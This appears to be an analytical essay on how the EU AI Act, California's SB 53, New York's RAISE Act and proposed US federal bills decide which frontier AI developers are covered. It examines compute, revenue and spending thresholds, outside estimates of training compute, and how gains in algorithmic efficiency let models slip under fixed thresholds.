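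At this stage, a developer cannot avoid the classification by showing that it has made a powerful model safe, because in the Commission's view the risk remains and the developer must still manage it. That seems right, since otherwise a company could use its promises of good behaviour to get out of the duties meant to check those promises.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. They apply once the model meets the test and end only if the Commission accepts the developer's case. Even then, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model later on other grounds. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

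The standard for winning an exemption changes over time because "most advanced" refers to the best models at the time of notification. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023, but today its developer could point out that the largest known run used about 40 times as much. The EU will not exempt such a model unless its developer asks, and the developer must do the safety work while it waits for a decision.

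The process is much weaker for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A model that matches the most advanced ones belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its compute, but for now the duty to notify depends only on compute, through the 10^25 threshold and a separate threshold for modified versions of models already in the class. A developer that matched the leading models using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have all the legal duties of the class but no obligation to tell the Commission about its model. The Commission would have to find the model itself or act on an alert from the scientific panel that advises it.

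### Models above the EU's threshold

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published the list by 4 December 2026. According to its help page for the Act, its AI Office has received information from the relevant developers since August 2025, and most of them have signed the Code of Practice. On 29 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security. The Commission did not publicly name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

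Anyone outside the Commission has to rely on estimates. The main source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI models. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries from twelve developers. Epoch grades its figures as high-precision, low-precision or speculative.

| Developer | Models on Epoch's list | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Grade |
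|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | High-precision |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Opus 4) | Speculative |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, Sora | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Low-precision |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 (Behemoth, still in training) | High-precision |
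| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Low-precision |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Low-precision |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Large 2) | Low-precision |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High-precision |
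| Aramco | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision (Inflection-2) |

Epoch's list differs from the set of developers that EU law covers. The AI Act applies only to models that a developer has put on the EU market, which may exclude some of the Chinese and Saudi models. Epoch also includes models at exactly 10^25 FLOP, whereas the Act requires more than that, so Inflection's reported figure would fall just short.

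The list is also old. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that people expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. The number of covered models has probably grown a good deal since, for reasons related to the fall in compute needed to reach a given ability.

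### How good the outside estimates are

Anyone can use the formula to closely estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes the model's size and training data, but most leading developers no longer do. Only 9 of the 33 estimates on the Epoch AI list are high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight entries have no figure, and Epoch included them because of how well the models performed and how much hardware their developers had. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data, marks whether each figure came from the developer or from Epoch. It leaves the figure blank if there is none, so a blank is not evidence that a model is below a threshold.

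For many language models from secretive companies, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses that relationship to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. To check the method, Epoch left out the models with known compute one at a time and predicted the compute of each. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. A developer's own estimate has to be within 30%.

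Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. For DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Both errors probably occurred because the method assumes that a model needed about as much compute as others with similar scores, so it overestimates the compute of any model that was trained unusually efficiently. Epoch tried to limit the problem by comparing new models only with fairly efficient ones. But the method is still least reliable for efficient models just below a threshold, where an outside check would be most useful.

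Epoch does not use scores to estimate training compute for "reasoning" models such as o1, which spend extra compute working through a problem before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It also lists 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they exceed it.

Another approach is to estimate how many chips each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers, covering their total compute for research, training and serving customers. The total shows what a company could train, but not how much compute went into a particular model. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can check a customer's compute, but this helps less when a developer trains in its own data centre.

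### Models above California's threshold

Published accounts disagree about whether any model has passed 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, published after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, states that none had, and that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Both claims were wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations by a calculation that anyone can repeat, so the threshold was only 2.6 times the compute used to train a model already more than a year old.

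In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* identified xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first model in its data to exceed 10^26. Its high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 is more than four times that level, which leaves plenty of room for error. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its main findings listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

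The Brookings article also says that about five to eight companies came under SB 53, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If no model had passed 10^26, a company could be covered only if it had already begun training one that would. The article seems to treat the $500 million revenue test as a separate way to be covered, but the test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Its list leaves out xAI, the company with the best evidence of having passed 10^26.

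The evidence for the others is weaker. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Anthropic may or may not have crossed the threshold in May 2025. The estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, is below the threshold, but an error of the method's average size could put the true figure above it. According to Epoch, OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more. A new flagship model therefore may not pass the threshold even if an earlier one did.

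A single training run above 10^26 operations is enough to bring a developer under SB 53, so OpenAI could be covered because of a model it never released.

Few public estimates of individual models' training compute exist for 2026, but the general evidence suggests that several developers are over the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year, or a doubling about every five months. At that rate, a company at 5 × 10^25 in mid-2025 would have passed 10^26 by the end of that year.

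Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle either. According to an estimate on the same page, Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Using the Commission's figure of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 and assuming 35% utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days and pass the EU's threshold in under six hours. Its owner, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is already the clearest case, but companies with much smaller sites could reach 10^26 in a few weeks.

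As of 4 December 2026, there is good evidence that xAI has trained models above 10^26, and Anthropic probably has. OpenAI, Google and Meta very likely have too, given their resources and the trend in training compute, though published figures for their models don't confirm it. The evidence for Microsoft is weaker, since Epoch examined its releases and found none that reached even 10^25 by mid-2025.

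## How the revenue and spending tests work

The upper tier of the three state laws requires both more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Revenue has no effect unless the compute threshold is also met, so a company with $100 billion in sales whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations is outside all three laws.

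### What the $500 million test counts

Gross revenue is the money a company takes in from its business before subtracting costs. A laboratory that sells $600 million of services is therefore above the threshold even if it loses $3 billion. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sold nothing has no gross revenue.

Accounting choices can determine whether a developer near a revenue threshold meets it. If customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud company's platform, and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the laboratory might book the full $600 million or only its own $480 million, depending on the contract.

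*California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or indirectly. The test therefore combines the revenue of parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. Without this rule, a large group could escape the upper tier by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

An investor that does not control a laboratory is not its affiliate, however large the investor's revenue. If a group with $80 billion in revenue owns 30% of a laboratory with no sales and has no control over it, the laboratory is in the lower tier. If the group buys the other 70%, the laboratory moves to the upper tier, even though its model and staff have not changed.

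Private companies do not have to publish their revenue, so outsiders may not know which tier a developer is in. New York's law should help. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state's new oversight office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed their ownership statements. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, plus any fees it owes. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is not much of a deterrent to a company with $500 million in sales.

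### How California and New York arrived at the figure

SB 53 had no revenue test until July 2025. The version the Assembly was considering that month applied to any developer that had started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The expert working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had reported that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide which developers should have duties. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded with a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

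In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold for full duties to $500 million and created the lower tier, which increased the duties of some smaller developers. Under the July amendments, a developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties and one with $300 million would have had all of them. Under the final law, both have the lighter duties.

The September amendments also made the figure harder to change. Earlier versions let the state's Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates every year from 2027, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The July version told the Attorney General to warn the Legislature if developers with less revenue might create substantial catastrophic risk, but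 barred the Attorney General from adding them to the law. Its drafters evidently thought a small developer might be dangerous, and wanted elected legislators to decide whether the law should cover one.

New York first used a spending test. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to amend it, covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to National Law Review. LegiPlex's *S08828* (2026) dates the amending bill to 8 January 2026. The bill became law on 27 March and replaced the original article with one that uses California's $500 million revenue test. A developer operating in both states now makes one calculation, but the change moved laboratories with large compute bills and few customers out of New York's upper tier.

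### Four companies under the state laws

Private labs seldom publish full accounts, so the effects are easiest to see with invented companies. Suppose each of these four started a training run above 10^26 operations in the summer of 2025.

| Company | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | AI development spending, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $3 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion |
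| Conglomerate | $80 billion (AI unit: $10 million) | $80 billion (AI unit: $30 million) | $80 billion (AI unit: $60 million) | $800 million |
| Pre-revenue laboratory | None | None | $10 million | $2.5 billion |
| Fast-growing company | $20 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |

The leading laboratory and the conglomerate are in California's upper tier from the day SB 53 takes effect in January 2026. The conglomerate is included because the test counts the whole group's revenue. If the test counted only the AI unit's own sales of $30 million, the unit would be in the lower tier.

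The pre-revenue laboratory is in the lower tier in both 2026 and 2027, although it has spent three times as much on AI as the conglomerate. If it doesn't release its models, it doesn't have to write a transparency report. Only developers in the upper tier have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Those summaries would be most useful from a laboratory that uses a powerful model only in-house.

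New York's original spending test would probably have covered this laboratory, because spending only 4% of its $2.5 billion on compute would have reached the $100 million threshold.

The fast-growing company is in the lower tier throughout 2026 because its 2025 revenue was $200 million. If its total sales for 2026 pass $500 million in July, it enters the upper tier on 1 January 2027, almost six months later.

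The lag can be much longer. Suppose a company's monthly sales rise in equal steps from $3 million in January 2026 to $80 million in December. It earns $498 million that year, just under the $500 million threshold, although its sales have exceeded that annual rate since July. Even if it earns $1.5 billion in 2027, it stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028, 18 months after its sales passed the $500 million rate. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been, the largest runs will grow about elevenfold in that time.

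An advantage of a calendar-year test is that a company that has already trained a frontier model knows on 1 January which tier it will be in for the year. The test probably suits an industry in which sales grow by 10% a year better than it suits AI, where some companies have multiplied their sales several times in a single year.

### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

The federal bill's forerunner, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a worse version of the same problem. Under this June discussion draft, the financial test used only the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer above 10^26 operations would have had duties under the frontier rules only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, and would have counted as large only above $500 million. The pre-revenue laboratory would have had no duties under those rules, however much it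 spent. The draft would also have overridden state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the laboratory might have lost its state duties without gaining any federal ones.

The FRONTIER Act applies its lowest tier to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. To reach the large tier, a developer must have both more than $50 million in revenue and more than $1 billion in spending over the previous 36 months. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. Spread evenly, $50 million is under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's revenue threshold.

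The spending test counts money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Spending counts when the company incurs it, even if its accounts spread the cost of a data centre over several years. The definition does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for development and for serving customers would have to divide their cost, but the bill has no rule for doing so. Because spending on security and safety testing counts, the test slightly penalises careful developers near a threshold.

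Developers would redo the calculation on the first day of every month. On 1 January 2027 the period would cover exactly 2024 to 2026, so the table's figures give these results:

- The leading laboratory, with $38 billion in revenue and $45 billion in AI spending, would be in the top tier.
- The fast-growing company, with $1.72 billion and $4 billion, would be in the large tier.
- The conglomerate would be in the lowest tier, because its AI spending is $200 million short of the large tier's minimum.
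- The pre-revenue laboratory would also be in the lowest tier. It has spent two and a half times the required $1 billion, but has earned only a fifth of the required $50 million.

The bill would therefore drop the conglomerate, which California puts in its upper tier, and would not add the pre-revenue laboratory. Groups such as Google and Meta spend far too much on AI to benefit from this. But an industrial or telecoms group that trained one large model cheaply would have much lighter federal duties than a laboratory with a fraction of its wealth.

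The bill's advantage is that it would cover fast-growing developers sooner. If the fast-growing company spent $300 million on AI in 2024 and $900 million, spread evenly, in 2025, its total passed $1 billion in October 2025. Had the bill been in force, the company would have joined the large tier on 1 November, 14 months before it reaches California's upper tier. After the law's first year, a newly large developer would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. Developers would also be slow to leave the tier, because a year of very high spending stays in the total for three years.

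The drafters clearly had heavily funded laboratories in mind when they chose the $1 billion AI spending test, but the $50 million revenue condition excludes those that have little revenue. That condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because the bill does not define gross revenue. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest would earn $80 million a year. Companies other than banks don't usually treat interest as revenue, so the laboratory would have a good argument that it didn't count. A regulator might disagree, and the laboratory's tier would then depend on how the dispute was resolved.

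The U.S. House of Representatives text defines one company as another's affiliate if it controls the other "through an intermediary", is controlled by the other through an intermediary, or shares a controller with it in the same way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since the June draft had the same wording, and a court might well interpret the definition to include direct ownership. California's phrase "directly or indirectly" avoids the problem.

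The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and aim for a level that covers the developers who present catastrophic risk and leaves out those who do not. If the Under Secretary found that a laboratory with $10 million in sales was dangerous, only Congress could lower the $50 million figure to bring it into the large tier.

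### Revenue from the system itself

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems based on their cost and sales, although press accounts describe it as reaching systems that could cause "catastrophic harm". The computing power used to develop a system must be worth more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. The company that operates the system and offers it to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including what affiliates earned from it. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after deciding that a serious incident had occurred.

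The department would have to update both definitions by regulation within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how dangerous the systems' abilities are.

If a test counts only revenue from the AI system, the conglomerate is not covered, because its AI unit earned $60 million and the rest of the group's $80 billion doesn't count. This answers one objection to counting a whole group's revenue, but attributing revenue to the system is a harder problem. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions can say what the chatbot earned, but a company that puts a model's answers at the top of its search pages and sells advertising beside them would have to decide how much of the advertising revenue came from the model.

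The company would also have to decide what counts as one system. Developers often replace their models, and the bill does not specify whether successive models under the same brand are a single system. If they are separate, a model released in March 2027 would have no 2026 revenue, and the shutdown power could not apply to it before January 2028. By then its developer may have replaced it. On that reading, even the leading laboratory, with $25 billion in sales, could keep its newest model outside the law. The department could close this gap in its regulations, and would need to, because the newest model is usually the most capable.

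Sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties. The revenue condition would be another obstacle to covering such a breach, since an unreleased model has no sales.

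### Does revenue measure the right thing?

The best argument for a revenue test is that training gets cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost about $70 million in 2024 should cost about $35 million in 2026, which many startups could raise. The revenue test keeps the full duties from applying to them and gives new companies time to find customers before they must pay for the paperwork. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

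Revenue is also fairly easy to check. Companies already calculate it for taxes and investors, and an auditor can confirm it without understanding how the model works. High revenue also suggests that many people use the company's products, so a dangerous flaw could reach more of them.

But revenue is a poor measure of what the laboratories that matter most here can afford. The pre-revenue laboratory spends an average of about $830 million a year on AI, so the $4 million assumed earlier for the upper tier's paperwork would add only about 0.5% to its budget. The same paperwork would take 0.8% of sales at a company just over the revenue threshold. The laboratory can afford the duties at least as well as that company, but it doesn't have to meet them.

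A company's revenue is also a poor guide to what its model can do. The working group whose report prompted the revenue test had warned against thresholds based on the developer, because "many small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky foundation models". It gave DeepSeek as an example. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations used this passage against SB 53, arguing that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

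DeepSeek is a weak example against this test. None of its models appears on Epoch AI's list of those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP up to mid-2025, so California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded them whatever the company earned. The trade groups also wrote as if the bill ignored smaller developers altogether, although the amendments they were discussing had just created the lower tier. Their point holds for a laboratory that has passed the compute threshold but has little revenue, because its model is as large as those of its covered rivals and a thief would gain as much by stealing it.

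The working group also worried that tests based on company size would catch established firms in other industries that were only exploring AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this because a bank or retailer must also pass the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which a firm only exploring AI wouldn't reach. For companies that do pass it, I think the state laws are right to count the whole corporate group's revenue, because the group can pay for safety work even if its AI unit can't.

 

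Requiring developers to meet either test, instead of both, would fit these companies better. If a developer above 10^26 operations entered the upper tier with either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in AI spending over three years, all four would be in it by January 2027. A startup that raised $40 million for a single training run would still be exempt. Spending is harder to verify than revenue, because officials would have to trust or inspect how a laboratory divides its costs. But a laboratory that has spent nearly $1 billion has investors who expect accounts, and few borderline cases would be as close as those the $500 million revenue line already creates.

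## Why the same capability needs less training compute each year

The legal thresholds are fixed numbers, but algorithmic efficiency keeps improving as researchers find better architectures, training methods and data. A developer can use an improvement to match last year's models with less compute, or to build a stronger model with the same compute.

Researchers usually express the rate of improvement as a factor, g, by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today will take 3 × 10^25 in a year. If a capability now takes F operations, the number of years before it fits under a threshold T is

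t = log(F ÷ T) ÷ log(g)

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's 10^25. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes 1 ÷ log10(g) years to fall from California's threshold to the EU's.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time to halve | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
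| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the slowest and fastest rates give estimates that differ by a factor of 400. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the model would still be just above the EU's threshold. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the model would need less than 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission generally doesn't treat models that small as general-purpose.

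### How fast the need for compute is falling

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year, and many later papers use that figure. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, so it excludes the gains developers now make in later stages.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data and got a higher figure. A benchmark, or standard test of AI ability, stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

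C = k × ln(F) + b

A model's capability can be written as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Models of the same generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe, so comparing them gives an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

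Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper by Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after another developer has reached it. This is closer to what an exempt rival does. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a public index of ten benchmarks, then fitted a line to the lowest compute used to reach each score level over time. The median line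 showed the compute required falling 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by Scher's judgement showed a fall of about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Each line runs through only two to eight models, and the rates for individual levels vary from about 2 to almost 30,000. The steepest line starts with Grok-3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, but the industry's methods can't have improved that much in a week. A reader commenting on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argued that inefficient models like Grok-3 were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44.

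The same reader disagreed with Scher much more about the method than about the likely result. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Using Scher's data, the reader predicted that a developer could match its score a year later with about 13 times less compute. Scher predicted 20 times less.

MIRI's figures are still probably too high for judging a legal threshold. Scher's compute data mostly leave out post-training, which the EU and California both count toward their thresholds. Scher also used reasoning models' scores at their highest effort setting, so part of the gain comes from extra computation when the model answers. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for those benchmarks. But Scher was right to include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out, because a developer that catches up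 by training on a stronger model's outputs is just as exempt as one that invents a better method.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributed about a threefold drop a year to algorithmic efficiency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

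Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates of how much less training compute the same capability needs each year. Their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The paper's author, who contributed to some of the estimates, considers the evidence poor and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Threefold therefore looks like a cautious assumption for a lawmaker, and a rate of sixfold to tenfold seems more likely.

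### Who benefits from the gains

If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests two explanations. One is that training data has improved, because developers now filter text heavily and generate material aimed at the tasks they care about. The other is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

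In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested whether efficiency gains depend on scale. They trained small models using the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but the largest experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than that.

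If they are right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good methods in larger and larger runs. A developer that stayed below a threshold would benefit less from the next such method than a covered developer whose runs kept growing. But a developer can buy or generate better data without a larger training run. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on larger runs.

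Developers with little compute can also invent efficient methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible for a developer limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2. Among innovations that did need significant compute, the amount required has doubled each year.

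The scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of how well a developer could compete without ever crossing a threshold. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 of that with no increase in compute. A developer that kept up with methods but never enlarged its training runs would therefore have fallen behind by about 0.25 units a year, roughly a quarter of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the developer would have lost slightly more in a year than the gap between first and tenth place. Ho and colleagues' range for the contribution of methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the yearly loss could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45.

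### GPT-5 and the move to later training

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial pre-training run. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance.

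In an example from Epoch AI, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. If the original training took 5 × 10^26 operations, split between the two stages in proportion to spending, the new training would take about 5.5 × 10^25. The developer would go from five times California's threshold to just over half of it.

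OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because this would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage while competitors were catching up. OpenAI's total research compute probably rose that year, but neither the EU nor California counts compute used for experiments that don't feed into the final model.

The saving is unlikely to recur every year. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and it would soon match pre-training compute. After that, more post-training would noticeably raise the total compute counted under the law.

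The two and a half years after GPT-4 weakened the assumption that the largest training run produces the best model. Most leading models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was one of the larger models, and it did not clearly beat its competitors on benchmarks.

### Buying capability at the time of use

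Reasoning models can also use more computation to answer a question, known as inference compute. The thresholds count only the computation that goes into making a model, so they exclude inference compute when a customer uses the finished model.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites work finding that using 10 times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. With 10 times the inference compute, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and its developer would still be below California's compute threshold. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

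A developer pays for training once, but it or its customers must pay for the extra inference compute every time they use the model. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That limits how much an exempt rival can gain from this approach, at least in markets where customers ask millions of ordinary questions. Extra inference compute helps most on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as some mathematics and programming.

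Cost offers much less protection against misuse. Someone looking for help with a weapon needs only a few good answers, so Ord expects inference scaling to let more models reach a dangerous level on such tasks. Scher cites a paper in which researchers used language models to develop software exploits for about $24 per success. A serious criminal group could afford ten or a hundred times as much.

Developers can also use inference for training, by letting a model work on problems for a long time and then training the next model on the results. Ord reports speculation that OpenAI trained o3 this way, using output from o1. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data isn't public. SB 53 doesn't specify whether that compute counts.

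Ord argues that inference could undermine compute thresholds. His argument is strongest if training runs stop growing, which looked quite possible when he wrote. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show training runs still growing about fivefold a year, so the leading developers still cross the thresholds. The problem is more serious for models just below a threshold, because their developers can use inference to close much of the gap.

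### More models above a fixed line

Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they let more developers afford a training run that crosses a threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $25 million in 2028. Many more companies could pay that, including ones whose models were far behind the leaders'.

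In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

These forecasts are hard to check because nobody seems to have published a recent count. By mid-2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first model at or above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list, the list had 33 such entries. At that pace, the total would be about 85 at the end of 2028, below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, so their forecast requires the pace to increase. It probably has, given the growth in training compute and Bertuzzi's report in April that people expected tens more models to cross the EU's line within months.

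Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. When it made the projection, its data contained only one, Grok-3. The start of 2027 is four weeks away, and public estimates of training compute are too scarce to tell whether the projection was right. Epoch AI also warns that its projections will increasingly undercount models, because developers are less likely to publish details of models far behind the leaders.

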